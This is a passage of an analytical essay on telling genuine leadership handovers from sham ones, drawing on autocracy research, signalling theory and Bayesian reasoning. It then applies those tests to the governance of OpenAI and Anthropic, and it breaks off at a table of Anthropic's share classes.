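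Praise for Stalin at Soviet party congresses grew as contradicting him became more dangerous. At the 1927 congress, when other leaders could still contradict him, 187 delegates referred to him 282 times. By the 1939 congress, more than half of the previous congress's participants had fallen victim to the purges, and speakers referred to him 3,134 times. Lazar Kaganovich did so 117 times in one speech. Readers of those speeches could not tell from the praise alone whether a speaker admired Stalin or feared him.

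In a disputed handover, officials' praise shows whom they think it safest to please. This evidence can be out of date, because officials may keep praising a retired leader from habit after he has lost the means to hurt them. Speechwriters also know that others will read the speeches, so a regime that wanted the new president to look independent could tell governors to quote him.

### Counting clients

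Appointments are harder to stage than speeches, because a post gives its holder real means of acting. *Dynamics of regime personalization and patron–client networks in Russia, 1999–2014* (Baturo and Elkink, 2016) uses data on who in the Russian elite was whose client, alongside expert ratings of each person's influence over policy. Their later book, *The new Kremlinology* (2021), divides personal rule into four parts: patronage networks, the weakening of institutions, media coverage that centres on the leader as a person, and steps to make his stay in office permanent. According to a summary of a lecture by Baturo, published by the Australian National University, Putin's network first became the dominant one, and he then rose above the coalition that had brought him there.

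Researchers can map much of a departing leader's network before any quarrel with the successor. For a handover, the most useful measure would be how many key officials owe their jobs to the old leader and how many to the new one, tracked year by year. Lázaro Cárdenas quickly shifted that balance in his favor in Mexico, while Medvedev hardly changed it in Russia.

Clients can change sides, though. In December 2021, Nursultan Nazarbayev's people held posts throughout Kazakhstan's state, but within weeks he lost control of the security services. Counting a leader's clients is therefore a better guide to whether he can call in favours than to whether those clients would back him in a crisis. Researchers also have to decide who counts as a client, since two people who once worked in the same office may be allies, rivals or near strangers.

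In their 2014 study *Office or Officeholder?*, Baturo and Elkink propose a way to separate an official's personal influence from the influence of the post. They look at how the expert ratings change when officials move between posts. If almost everyone who becomes, say, chief of staff gains about two points, the post is probably worth two points. If people usually lose three points on taking a post and one man loses only half a point, the two and a half points he kept probably reflect his personal influence.

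This method works best in the middle ranks, where many people pass through the same jobs, but disputed handovers happen at the very top. When Putin moved from president to prime minister, he took a lower post and still had a higher average rating than his successor. It is hard to tell how much of that rating reflects Putin himself, because only three people have ever held the Russian presidency, which gives little information about how much influence the office carries by itself. People also tend to get powerful posts because they are already powerful, which makes it harder to separate a person's own influence from that of the post.

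### What changes when a retired leader dies

All this work concerns a single country, where it is hard to know what would have happened if the old leader had really gone. In 2024, three political scientists addressed that problem with data on 265 autocratic regimes in 122 countries from 1950 to 2019. The data set has 4,799 country-years, each covering one country in one year. Their main test excluded regime founders, who had no predecessor in the regime, which left about half the data.

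Researchers needed a measure of power that they could apply as easily to Tanzania in 1988 as to China in 2005. One earlier index relies on experts to judge each year whether a ruler controls appointments, the party and the army, but even a specialist may struggle to say whether that control grew from one year to the next. Another counts the moves a ruler makes to strengthen himself. Insecure rulers may make more of these moves than secure ones, so a high count can be a sign of weakness.

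The new index is based on how often politicians' names appear in print. The researchers took lists of each country's living politicians from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, and searched for the names in Google Books Ngram, which records how often words and phrases appear in 28 million books, reports, magazines and other publications. For each year, they divided the number of publications that mention the ruler by the number that mention the most prominent living politician who had never been the country's chief executive, and took the logarithm of the result.

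If 600 publications mention a president and 200 mention his best-known minister, the ratio is 3 and the index is about 1.1, roughly the average in the data. If mentions of the president double while the minister's stay the same, the index rises to about 1.8. The division matters because American libraries, which supplied most of the books, hold far more about some countries than others.

#### Using deaths to isolate the cause

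Simply comparing rulers who have a living predecessor with those who don't would be misleading. Leaders tend to retire alive in countries with strong institutions, which also limit the next ruler. Some retiring leaders also choose weak successors on purpose. Either pattern would make a living predecessor appear to weaken a ruler who would have been weak anyway.

The researchers compared each ruler's index before and after his predecessor died. A ruler's country, character and route to power do not change on the day of the death, so if his index rises afterwards, the death is a plausible cause. They scored each predecessor by his average index while in office, and set the score to zero once he died. About 72 per cent of the deaths came from natural illness and less than 7 per cent from assassinations or other plots, so successors caused few of them.

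On this measure, a living predecessor of average strength lowers the ruler's power by about 17 per cent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) in the same year, and by about 24 per cent in the long run. If the scores follow a bell curve, a ruler who would otherwise rank above half of all rulers ranks above only about 43 per cent of them in the same year and about 41 per cent in the long run.

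This average effect is modest, and the averages cover very different men. Hu Jintao, who led the Chinese party until 2012, scores about 0.83 as a predecessor, slightly below average. Julius Nyerere, who led Tanzania until 1985 and left loyal officers throughout the army when he retired, scores 2.08. Roughly speaking, publications had mentioned Nyerere eight times as often as the next politician, and Hu a little over twice as often.

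The researchers ran several checks on whether a predecessor's death caused the current ruler to gain power. Rulers whose predecessors were about to die were not already gaining power faster than others. Predecessors who were already dead, and former leaders from a regime that had since fallen, did not have the same effect. The result also held when the researchers used only natural deaths.

#### Whom the new ruler can appoint

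The index does not show how a retired leader holds his successor back, so the researchers used a database of cabinet ministers in 177 countries between 1966 and 2016. When the predecessor's score was one standard deviation higher, the share of ministers first appointed by the current ruler was 6.6 percentage points lower. The predecessor's appointees also got more attention in print, while the current ruler's got less.

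They found a similar pattern in senior appointments to the ruling party and the army, but no consistent effect on elections, legislatures or the number of legal parties. The old leader seems to exert influence mainly through who is appointed to senior posts.

Time alone could produce part of the cabinet result, because any ruler appoints more of the cabinet as the years pass, and the longer he stays, the more likely his predecessor is to have died. The main test controls for how long the ruler has served, but the published list of controls for the cabinet test does not include this.

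#### Where the effect disappears

The effect was strongest in regimes built on a ruling party, such as China's. It was smaller and less certain in military regimes, and close to zero in personalist regimes, where power centres on one man instead of a party or an army.

The researchers suggest that informal influence needs some formal structure to work through. A retired party leader can speak to a central committee that meets regularly and has a say in promotions. In a personalist regime, such institutions are usually weak, and the new leader can ignore them. Another reason may be that the few personalist rulers who retire are unusual, since the most personalistic leaders in the data mostly died in office or fell to coups and revolts.

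If the finding is right, it should reduce, but not remove, the suspicion that a retired strongman will keep ruling through his chosen successor. Nazarbayev kept broad control for almost three years, and an average near zero can include a few patrons who dominated their successors and others whose successors broke away at once.

#### Fame is not power

How often a name appears in print measures attention, which often but not always follows power. In the spring of 1989, Zhao Ziyang was in the news around the world in the same weeks that he lost his post as general secretary. The researchers tested their index against other signs of power and found that it rises with a leader's time in office, his margin in competitive elections and expert ratings of his influence. The connection with expert judgement is real but fairly loose. A rise of one standard deviation in their index goes with a rise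 of about 0.27 standard deviations in the index based on expert judgement.

The gap between fame and power also affects the test that uses deaths. When a famous predecessor dies, writers may start to treat his successor as the country's main figure and mention him more, even if the successor has gained no power. The cabinet result helps somewhat, because the share of newly appointed ministers does not depend on how often anyone writes about them.

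The index never compares a ruler with his predecessor, which is a more serious limit for studying sham handovers. The researchers left out former chief executives so that a predecessor's death would not automatically raise the ruler's score. This made sense for their purpose, but it means that a placeholder with obscure ministers can get a high score while his patron makes all the important decisions. The study can therefore show that retired leaders tend to limit their successors, but it cannot identify a successor who is only a front.

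### Rulers who hold no post

Before measuring a ruler's power, researchers have to decide who the ruler is. In the 2024 study, they generally chose the president, the prime minister or the communist party's general secretary, depending on the system. They made exceptions when someone in another position was clearly senior, but they typically required that person to hold a high post in the government, the party or the army, so that the choice wouldn't rest on their own opinion.

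Under this rule, nobody counts as the ruler after giving up their last office, whatever they do next, so it leaves out the people who matter most here. Deng Xiaoping would have counted until he stepped down as chair of the party's military commission in November 1989, but during his southern tour of 1992 he would have been classed as a retired predecessor. A group of "retired leaders" chosen this way may therefore include a few who were still in charge along with others who only gave advice, and the average effect mixes the two.

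Looking only at titles leads to other errors. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his formal chairmanship in Libya in 1979 and took the ceremonial title "Brotherly Leader and Guide of the Revolution" but continued to rule. In Panama, the military commanders Omar Torrijos and Manuel Noriega dominated the civilian presidents. Baturo and Elkink also point out that the importance of a post can change with its holder. General secretary of the Soviet party was a minor post until Stalin used it to build a following, and after him it was the top post in the country.

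As a remedy, Baturo and Elkink propose starting with people instead of offices. A survey that asks experts to rate the hundred most influential individuals, whether or not they hold a post, can identify someone like Jean Monnet, who shaped French and European policy without ever winning an election. But this brings back the opinions that a strict rule was meant to keep out, and experts will also underrate a patron who hides well enough.

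Requiring a leader to hold a senior post would affect how researchers classify Bidzina Ivanishvili of Georgia. They would have to rule him out as leader from late 2013 to 2018, consider him while he chaired the ruling party, rule him out again after he left in 2021, and then decide whether his later title of honorary chairman counts.

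## Which evidence separates a real handover from a sham

Bidzina Ivanishvili's titles do not settle whether he was running Georgia. Better evidence would be an act that a leader who had really given up power would do readily, but that a pretender would avoid because he would lose too much by it. Economists call such an act a costly signal.

### What makes a signal believable

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out the idea for employers who cannot tell how productive applicants are until after hiring them. Asking them doesn't help, since they would all claim to be good. Education can help, even if it teaches nothing useful for the job, as long as able people find it easier to get.

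In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. The same education costs the more able applicants half as much as it costs the others, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to everyone who has reached a certain standard of education and 1 to everyone else. Suppose that reaching the standard costs a less able applicant 1.5 and a more able one 0.75. Because reaching it raises pay by 1, only the more able applicants do so. The employer then finds that every educated recruit is worth 2, so it has no reason to change the rule.

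If the standard costs a less able applicant only 0.8, everyone reaches it and the employer learns nothing. If it costs him 2.5, it costs a more able applicant 1.25, and nobody reaches it. Any standard that costs the less able applicant between 1 and 2 will separate the two groups.

Spence calls it critical that a signal be easier to send for the people it is supposed to identify. It is not enough for the signal to be hard to send, because if it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice. The Nobel Prize's short account, *A. Michael Spence*, gives an example from later research on firms that pay dividends to show that they are profitable. An unprofitable firm can announce good results as easily as a profitable one, but it will struggle to keep paying out cash.

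Spence also separates signals, which people can change, from "indices", which they cannot. A retired ruler's age is an index that helps predict how long he could keep control, but not whether he wants to.

The job applicants in this model enter the market too rarely to earn a reputation for honesty, and most rulers similarly retire only once. But Ivanishvili retired twice, so observers could judge his second retirement by what had followed the first.

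### Why resigning is a weak signal

Leaders can gain much by leaving office. Anderson (2010), in *The Ex-Presidents*, calls George Washington the first modern political figure to retire deliberately from his nation's highest office. George III reportedly said that Washington would be "the greatest man in the world" if he refused a crown and retired. Anderson thinks Washington wanted later generations to judge him well and knew that only an orderly departure would achieve this. A leader who resigns today can hope for similar praise and for easier relations with foreign governments. Much of this benefit comes as soon as he announces his departure, before anyone can see what he does next.

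Suppose an ambitious leader values control of the government at 100. If he resigns in favour of a placeholder, he expects to keep 90 per cent of his control, but he runs a 10 per cent risk that the placeholder will turn on him and he will lose everything. On average he keeps 0.9 × 90, or 81, so he loses 19. A sincere leader values control at only 20 and is willing to give up all of it. If resigning earns either of them praise worth 30, the ambitious leader gains 11 by resigning in name only, and the sincere leader gains 10 by leaving for good. Both resign and can make the same speech, so neither the resignation nor the speech shows which leader is sincere.

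| Choice | Gain if people praise any resignation | Gain if people praise only an irreversible transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious leader resigns in name | 30 − 19 = 11 | −19 |
| Ambitious leader gives up control for good | 30 − 100 = −70 | −70 |
| Sincere leader gives up control for good | 30 − 20 = 10 | 10 |

If leaders receive praise only for an irreversible transfer of power, an ambitious leader stays in office because he would lose more than he gained however he left, while a sincere leader still leaves. A departure is then good evidence of what the leader wants.

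No amount of praise for resignation alone would make only the honest leader resign. If the praise is worth less than 19, both leaders stay, and if it is worth more than 20, both resign. Between 19 and 20, only the ambitious leader resigns. Spence's condition fails here because the ambitious leader loses slightly less by resigning than the honest leader does.

Praising leaders just for resigning may tempt even the sincere leader to fake a handover. He would lose only 3.8 by doing so, which is 19 per cent of 20, so he would gain 26.2 instead of 10, and only his dislike of deceiving people would stop him.

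If the risk of betrayal rises from 10 to 25 per cent, the ambitious leader loses 32.5 from a sham, which is more than he gains from the praise, so he stays in office. Versteeg and colleagues counted only two successes in six attempts to install a controllable successor, so the real risk may often be higher than 10 per cent. But leaders may overestimate their successors' loyalty, and a leader who has reached a term limit will lose all control without a sham. He then loses nothing from the sham and keeps 81 that he would otherwise lose. Putin's departure from the presidency in 2008 is therefore almost no evidence of how much he wanted to keep power, because the constitution required him to leave.

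A leader can make a handover nearly, but never completely, irreversible by letting the successor replace the people who command troops and police, giving up leadership of the ruling party, and accepting a lifetime bar on returning to office. A leader who wants to keep power would be reluctant to take any of these steps because each removes a means of control.

### Weighing one piece of evidence against another

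Evidence is rarely as clear as in this example. A sincere leader may keep a party office, and an insincere one may let his successor win a few arguments. An observer therefore has to judge how much more likely each piece of evidence would be in a real handover than in a sham.

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide for intelligence analysts, compares weak evidence to a fever. A fever is a good sign that a patient is ill, but it is little help in identifying the illness because so many illnesses cause it. The guide recommends checking each piece of evidence against every explanation, since people who start with a favourite explanation usually find plenty of evidence that fits it and don't notice that the same evidence fits the others.

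Political scientists have borrowed a more exact version of this idea from probability theory. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, set out how to use it in studies of single cases. The observer begins with the odds of one explanation against another, before looking at the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, gives the new odds:

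new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that a handover is real at 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3. The departing leader then announces that his successor is fully in charge. Every sincere leader says this, and so do 90 per cent of those staging a sham. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so the chance that the handover is real rises to only 27 per cent.

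Some months later the successor dismisses the patron's security chief against the patron's wishes. If this is ten times as likely after a real handover as after a sham, the odds that the handover is real go up tenfold, and the chance rises to 79 per cent. Counting 10,000 imaginary handovers gives the same result if the dismissal happens in 20 per cent of real handovers and 2 per cent of shams.

| | Real handovers | Shams | Share that are real |
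|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2,500 | 7,500 | 25% |
| The leader says his successor is in charge | 2,500 | 6,750 | 27% |
| The successor also dismisses the security chief | 500 | 135 | 79% |

All these figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often sham handovers occur, or how often successors dismiss security chiefs after real or sham ones. The result also depends heavily on the observer's initial estimate. The same evidence would raise a 10 per cent probability that the handover is real to 55 per cent, and a 50 per cent probability to 92 per cent. If the dismissal were only three times as likely after a real handover as after a sham, the 79 per cent result would fall to 53 per cent.

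Fairfield and Charman accept that such numbers are partly arbitrary. They suggest, among other things, reporting the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own starting odds. Readers who disagree about a case can then see whether they disagree about the evidence or about the starting odds.

Their method also avoids counting the same evidence twice, by judging how likely each new item is given the earlier ones. Once a successor has dismissed the patron's security chief, the dismissal of the chief's deputy is much less surprising, whether the handover is real or a sham. If the second dismissal is only twice as likely after a real handover as after a sham, it raises the chance that the handover is real from 79 to 88 per cent. Multiplying the odds by ten again would give 97 per cent, which is far too high.

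The absence of an event is also evidence, though often weak. In the imaginary count, most successors never dismiss the security chief even after a real handover, perhaps because they are happy with him. If he keeps his job, the chance that the handover is real drops only from 27 to 23 per cent.

### Five tests in order of strength

The best tests look for events that outsiders can see and that a leader faking a handover could hardly allow. By that standard, the evidence ranks in this order: appointments, open disagreements, the former leader's route back to office, investigations and obedience.

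**Who appoints and dismisses.** A patron who lets his successor replace the people he acts through will soon lose the power he kept. Appointments are also public and frequent, so observers need not wait for a quarrel between the two. Jiang, Xi and Xie's *In the Shadows of Great Men* (2024), a study of predecessors' deaths, suggests that appointments are probably the main way living predecessors hold rulers back. The most important posts are those that command soldiers, police and prosecutors. Observers should check what the patron wanted as well as who got the job, because removing a man the patron was tired of shows little about who holds power.

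**Who wins open disagreements.** If the patron clearly loses on something he badly wanted, that can be stronger evidence of a real handover than a dozen ordinary appointments. This test ranks lower because such disagreements are rare and the two people may hide them. The best evidence meets both tests at once, as when the successor dismisses an important official whom the patron has publicly defended.

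One piece of evidence is whether the law bars the leader from returning to office. Among constitutional limits, only a lifetime limit closes that route. In *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders*, Baturo found that leaders who were permanently barred were less likely to stay in politics. He concludes that leaders stay only because they hope to regain the highest office.

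Staying in politics is a fairly weak sign of a sham. According to Anderson, the former Belgian prime minister Jean-Luc Dehaene served as a mayor after losing a national election, and Taft became chief justice. In Baturo's data on 1,171 former leaders from 1960 to 2010, almost half of those who escaped prison and exile stayed in politics in some way. If every pretender stayed and half of all sincere leaders did too, the likelihood ratio would be one half, and learning that a leader had stayed would lower a 25 per cent chance that the handover was real to 14 per cent. Being unable to return to office is also weaker evidence of a real handover than it looks, because a patron who can never hold the office again may still control the person who does.

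An inquiry into a retired leader or his family is strong evidence of a real handover, because it needs police and prosecutors who will act against his wishes. The absence of an inquiry shows little, since many former leaders give nobody a reason to investigate. Rival factions can also use inquiries against each other, and in that case an inquiry may show that the former leader has lost power without showing that he committed a crime.

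**Whom officials obey** is closest to what an observer wants to know, but it ranks last as evidence because outsiders seldom see it. Speeches, seating plans and polls mostly reflect guesses about who is in charge. Evidence of an actual decision, such as a leaked record of whom a minister phoned before signing an order, would deserve much more weight.

Applied to the main cases, the five tests would have given these results.

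| Test | Deng after 1987 | Lee after 1990 | Putin, 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | He chose Jiang Zemin to replace Zhao Ziyang | Goh Chok Tong recruited many of his own ministers | His associates held the main security posts |
| Open disagreements | He overruled Zhao on martial law | Goh risked a by-election despite Lee's doubts | Medvedev got his way on Libya but not on a second term |
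| The way back | He could still summon the party's leaders | He led the ruling party for two more years | He could run again after one term |
| Investigation | Other veterans blamed his policies on Zhao | Goh ordered an inquiry into Lee's flat | Medvedev's government never put it to the test |
| Obedience | The army enforced martial law, though he was still its lawful commander | Tommy Koh sought his blessing for a censorship review | Medvedev's chief of staff cleared governors' names with him |

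The order of the tests matters most for Lee and Putin, whose results are mixed. The Libya vote alone would have made Medvedev look independent, though Putin's appointees surrounded him. Someone who knew only about Koh's visit to Lee would have doubted Goh's independence, though Goh had just called, or was about to call, a by-election that Lee thought risky.

### If the dispute was staged

A patron could stage a public argument with his successor and lose it, so that the American and European governments whose approval he wants would think the successor was independent. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* warns against dismissing such a suspicion just because there is no evidence for it, since a well-planned deception should leave little evidence.

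Fairfield and Charman show that the strength of evidence depends on the alternative explanation. If police find suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder and the only other suspect is a stranger, the glove is strong evidence against A. It is much weaker evidence if the other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have taken the glove and left it there. Similarly, a successor's victory is strong evidence against an ordinary sham, but weaker evidence against a sham whose patron is willing to stage a defeat.

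If a third of pretenders staged the dismissal of their own security chief as often as a real successor would carry one out, the dismissal would occur in 8 per cent of shams instead of 2 per cent. It would then be only two and a half times as likely after a real handover as after a sham. The observer who reached 79 per cent would now reach 48 per cent, so the possibility of staging would remove most of the dismissal's value as evidence.

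When a new leader removes one of the patron's friends from a post, the choice of replacement can help show whether the quarrel was staged. A patron who wants only the appearance of defeat will make sure that another friend gets the job, as happened when Medvedev removed the mayor of Moscow and an associate of Putin's replaced him. If the post goes to someone who owes the patron nothing, the patron has lost control of it, whether or not he agreed to the quarrel. He therefore risks little by staging a dispute over a speech or a minor law, but a lot by staging one over the secret police. The intelligence guide suggests noting beside each item how easily someone could fake it, and appointments to lead security forces would be hard to fake.

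Anyone who still suspects that a handover is a sham should be able to name an event that would change their mind. Otherwise no evidence could disprove their theory, which was Robert Dahl's complaint about some theories of a ruling elite.

### When a free successor defers

A new president may usually take her predecessor's advice because he knows more than she does, as the fictional President Brook's successor did. Frequent visits to his house are therefore weak evidence of either a real handover or a sham.

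If a successor has rejected her patron's advice on something he cared about and kept her post, her later agreement with him looks voluntary. If she has never refused him, an observer can look at what happened just before she agreed, especially whether she changed her mind after learning that he was angry.

Jiang Zemin may be an example of a successor who deferred to a retired leader. According to The Diplomat's *The End of Senior Politics in China* (2022), a source close to the centre of power said that the retired Deng was so worried about the future of reform that he decided to depose Jiang. Chen Yun and other veterans stopped him. One of them, Bo Yibo, reportedly told Deng that he had already brought down three leaders and could not have his way again. Deng gave in, but Jiang "got the message", and a year later he declared that reform and opening must not change for a long time.

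The story is secondhand, and Jiang may have come to support reform for his own reasons. If it is accurate, Jiang later agreed with Deng at least partly because he had learned that Deng was prepared to remove him. The story also suggests that Deng's power was limited, since by then he needed the other veterans' consent to dismiss a general secretary. Even so, the threat alone was enough to make Jiang comply.

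A successor who quarrels with the patron is not necessarily independent. Dmitry Medvedev called Putin's words on Libya "unacceptable" but handed him the presidency a year later.

### Agreement on policy

Leaders usually choose successors who share their opinions, so the two will agree about taxes, foreign policy and most other things whether or not the patron has kept control. For this reason, none of the five tests measures how far the successor has changed the patron's policies.

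A long record of agreement between successor and patron can still mislead people, because each instance looks like new evidence. Suppose that successors adopt the patron's budget in 95 per cent of shams and 90 per cent of real handovers. Seeing one such budget lowers the chance of a real handover from 25 per cent to 24 per cent. If an observer treated ten such budgets as independent evidence, the chance would fall to 16 per cent. But the first budget has already shown that the successor and patron have similar views, so the other nine add almost nothing.

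Observers learn more from matters on which a successor's interests differ from the patron's, even when the two agree on policy. Any president who means to govern would like to choose her own security chief, know where the state's money goes and decide whether to run again. If she leaves all of these to the patron for years, shared opinions can't explain it. Changes of policy are poor evidence of independence, because a patron may be happy for his placeholder to sound liberal, as Putin probably was when Medvedev criticised the Russian economy in 2009.

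### Leaders with no safe way out

Treating a former leader's exposure to investigation as a sign of a real handover could persuade leaders never to leave office, since they would have to risk prison to prove they had given up power.

Some evidence supports this fear. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, compared leaders who had presided over mass atrocities with leaders who had not. The two groups used to go into exile at almost identical rates. Since 1998, when governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court and British police arrested the former Chilean ruler Augusto Pinochet, leaders with atrocities on their record have been about six times less likely to go into exile. Krcmaric did not study leaders who stay at home and rule through a successor, but a ruler who no longer trusts exile to be safe has more reason to consider it. He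 also expects the threat of prosecution to deter some atrocities, a benefit that would be lost if the threat were removed.

Democratic Audit's opinion piece *It's distasteful* (2016), which argues for giving despots an easy exit, says that transitions to democracy are more likely to fail in countries that punish their former leaders. This may be partly because countries that are already unstable are more likely to punish them.

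Denying protection to every leader who gives up power can prevent real departures without preventing shams. Suppose, in the earlier example, that any leader who loses control also faces a punishment that he values at 25. Leaving for good now costs the sincere leader 45, which is more than the praise of 30, so he stays in office. The ambitious leader faces the punishment only if his sham fails, so it adds just 2.5 to the sham's cost, for a total of 21.5. He still resigns in name if people praise any resignation.

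If the law protects both leaders from the punishment, the sincere leader leaves again. Protection does not persuade the ambitious leader to give up control for good, because he would still lose 100 by doing so. He will stop pretending only if observers reserve their praise for an irreversible transfer. A safe exit and a strict standard of evidence therefore work best together.

Telling a real handover from a sham means separating a former leader's safety from his power. A pension and bodyguards give him no say over the government. Anderson tells how Lech Wałęsa, the former president of Poland, asked for his old job as a shipyard electrician when his severance pay ran out after three months, and parliament quickly passed a pension law. American presidents had no pension until 1958. Baturo argues that leaders leave office more easily when they can expect a decent career afterwards and have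 seen earlier leaders enjoy one.

Immunity from prosecution is harder to judge. A law that covers a president's official acts, and that courts can interpret, is compatible with a real handover because it protects him without letting him instruct anyone. An informal arrangement in which his friends run the prosecutor's office is a strong sign of a sham, because it protects him only as long as he controls appointments. Kazakhstan's old law fell between the two. It shielded Nursultan Nazarbayev's family property but also required officials to clear policy with him. Observers could have accepted much of the protection while objecting to that requirement.

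Legal protection is worth less to a leader if his successor can repeal it, as Nazarbayev discovered. This may be the best reason a sincere leader could give for keeping some hold on the next government. He could also cite *When Can Dictators Go It Alone?* (2023), which uses data on leadership changes in authoritarian regimes and finds that new rulers are less likely to break power-sharing arrangements when retired leaders and party elders can still oversee them. A clean departure may therefore leave the public with a more dangerous successor.

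That finding supports oversight by a group, but it doesn't mean one retired leader must hold that power in secret. A departing leader who fears what his successor might do can ask for a court or council with published powers and members he did not choose. If he insists that only he can provide that safeguard, he is asking to keep control.

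## AI companies whose leaders say others control them

Some AI companies say they have set up a safeguard of this kind, an outside body with written powers over the people in charge. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says that a nonprofit foundation controls it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that independent trustees elect most of its directors. Neither company's chief executive has announced that he is leaving, so these arrangements would not be sham handovers even if they proved weak. But both companies ask the public to believe that someone else could overrule their leaders, and observers can check that claim with the same ranked tests they would use for a retired ruler. Only the test about a leader's way back needs adapting, so that it covers whether a chief executive could return after the board dismissed him.

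### The board that could fire Altman

In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Bloomberg interviewer that people should not trust any one person with AI. He said he had no special voting shares and "the board can fire me. I think that's important." He was right about the law, because a nonprofit's board governed all of OpenAI, including the company that sold its products. The directors had a duty to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of investors' profits.

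On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman returned four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

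The dismissal showed that the board's legal right to remove Altman was real. The dispute that followed was a clear test of who held power, because Altman and the directors wanted opposite outcomes and both cared a great deal. Altman won, and the board could not keep a successor in office. It named two interim chief executives in three days, and the first, Mira Murati, signed the employees' letter. That letter gave outsiders rare evidence of whom an organisation's staff will obey.

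The board could not remove Altman against the combined wishes of the staff and the main investor, but it is unclear whether he would have won without their support. Many employees expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they stood to lose a lot if the company collapsed. The board had also explained little about its decision. Staff may have acted out of loyalty, self-interest or a belief that the directors were wrong. Altman also made concessions, giving up his board seat until March 2024 and accepting an outside review of what had happened.

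A court record suggests that the board's power had also depended on who sat on it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the directors who removed Altman. In October 2025 he testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought against the company. He said he had considered proposing the removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors had left earlier in 2023. So when Altman told Bloomberg that the board could fire him, at least one director believed that it had only recently gained that power.

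The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The review could have gone against Altman, but directors who had joined the board in the deal that brought him back oversaw it, and OpenAI has never published the full report.

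The episode probably affects what later directors dare to do, even if they never discuss it. Suppose that replacing a chief executive who deserves it brings a board 10 units of benefit, and a mass walkout does 50 units of harm. If *p* is the chance that staff accept the decision, the board should act only if 10*p* is greater than 50(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above about 83 per cent. The figures are invented, but few directors who remember November 2023 would be that confident. They may still have learned how to handle a dismissal better, for instance by explaining their reasons at once and talking to senior staff first.

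### What OpenAI's Foundation can do

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26 per cent of the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object to the change.

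The settlement terms give the nonprofit more control than an earlier plan would have. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said that proposals before the settlement would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little real control over the business.

| Decision | Who can make it | What weakens the check |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing the company's directors | The Foundation's board | Many of its members also sit on the company's board |
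| Judging whether a model is safe enough to release | Altman, or someone designated in his place, after advice from an internal group | The adviser and the decider both work for the company |
| Halting a release, even of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The committee must learn of the problem in time and be willing to act |

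California's attorney general wrote the powers over directors and releases into a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general required advance notice of significant governance changes. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

Appointments are the strongest kind of evidence, and on paper the Foundation does well on them because it can replace every director of the company. But Altman himself sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, and a person on both would have to overrule as a Foundation director what he had approved as a company director. Aprill thinks the money matters too, since with so much at stake "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

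OpenAI responds to such criticism by saying that the nonprofit remains in control and now has far more money for its work. It has also taken steps to separate the boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and who can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. These choices are some evidence that the company does not want a docile Foundation. But Kolter and Christiano cannot dismiss anyone without the support of directors who sit on both boards.

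Nobody has publicly reported the committee halting a release that Altman wanted. This is weak evidence in either direction. Altman may hold back models that he expects the committee to stop, as the British officials whom Carl Friedrich described held back policies that Parliament would dislike. Or the committee may trust his judgement and never test its own power. The committee's right to halt a model that has passed every internal threshold is useful because the members would not have to prove that anyone broke a rule, though they would have to accept the blame for the delay.

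OpenAI may soon have to tell outsiders more. Aprill points out that the public can't easily tell how well such a company is governed, because the law requires it to publish so little. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public, but had not decided when to list.

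A stock market listing could also change the arrangement. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, wrote that a little-known "Class N" share lets the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells its whole 26 per cent stake. Bracy, who had campaigned for California to intervene, thinks the US Securities and Exchange Commission should now look at the arrangement. The share also protects the Foundation's control from dilution when the company sells more stock. If the Foundation sold its whole stake, it would have less reason to be swayed by profits, though it would also lose one reason to watch the business closely.

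A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement, should the company's structure make it hard to go public at a good price. The attorneys general could refuse. But the Foundation's powers rest on that agreement, so OpenAI's critics have to rely on two elected officials, and whoever succeeds them, to keep it as it is. Kazakhstan's law on its first president similarly gave Nursultan Nazarbayev the powers he wanted only until his successor repealed it.

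### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's leaders have not faced anything like the events of November 2023, so the evidence about them comes mostly from documents. The company went public in November 2026, and its prospectus describes who votes on what.

| Share | Holder | Vote |
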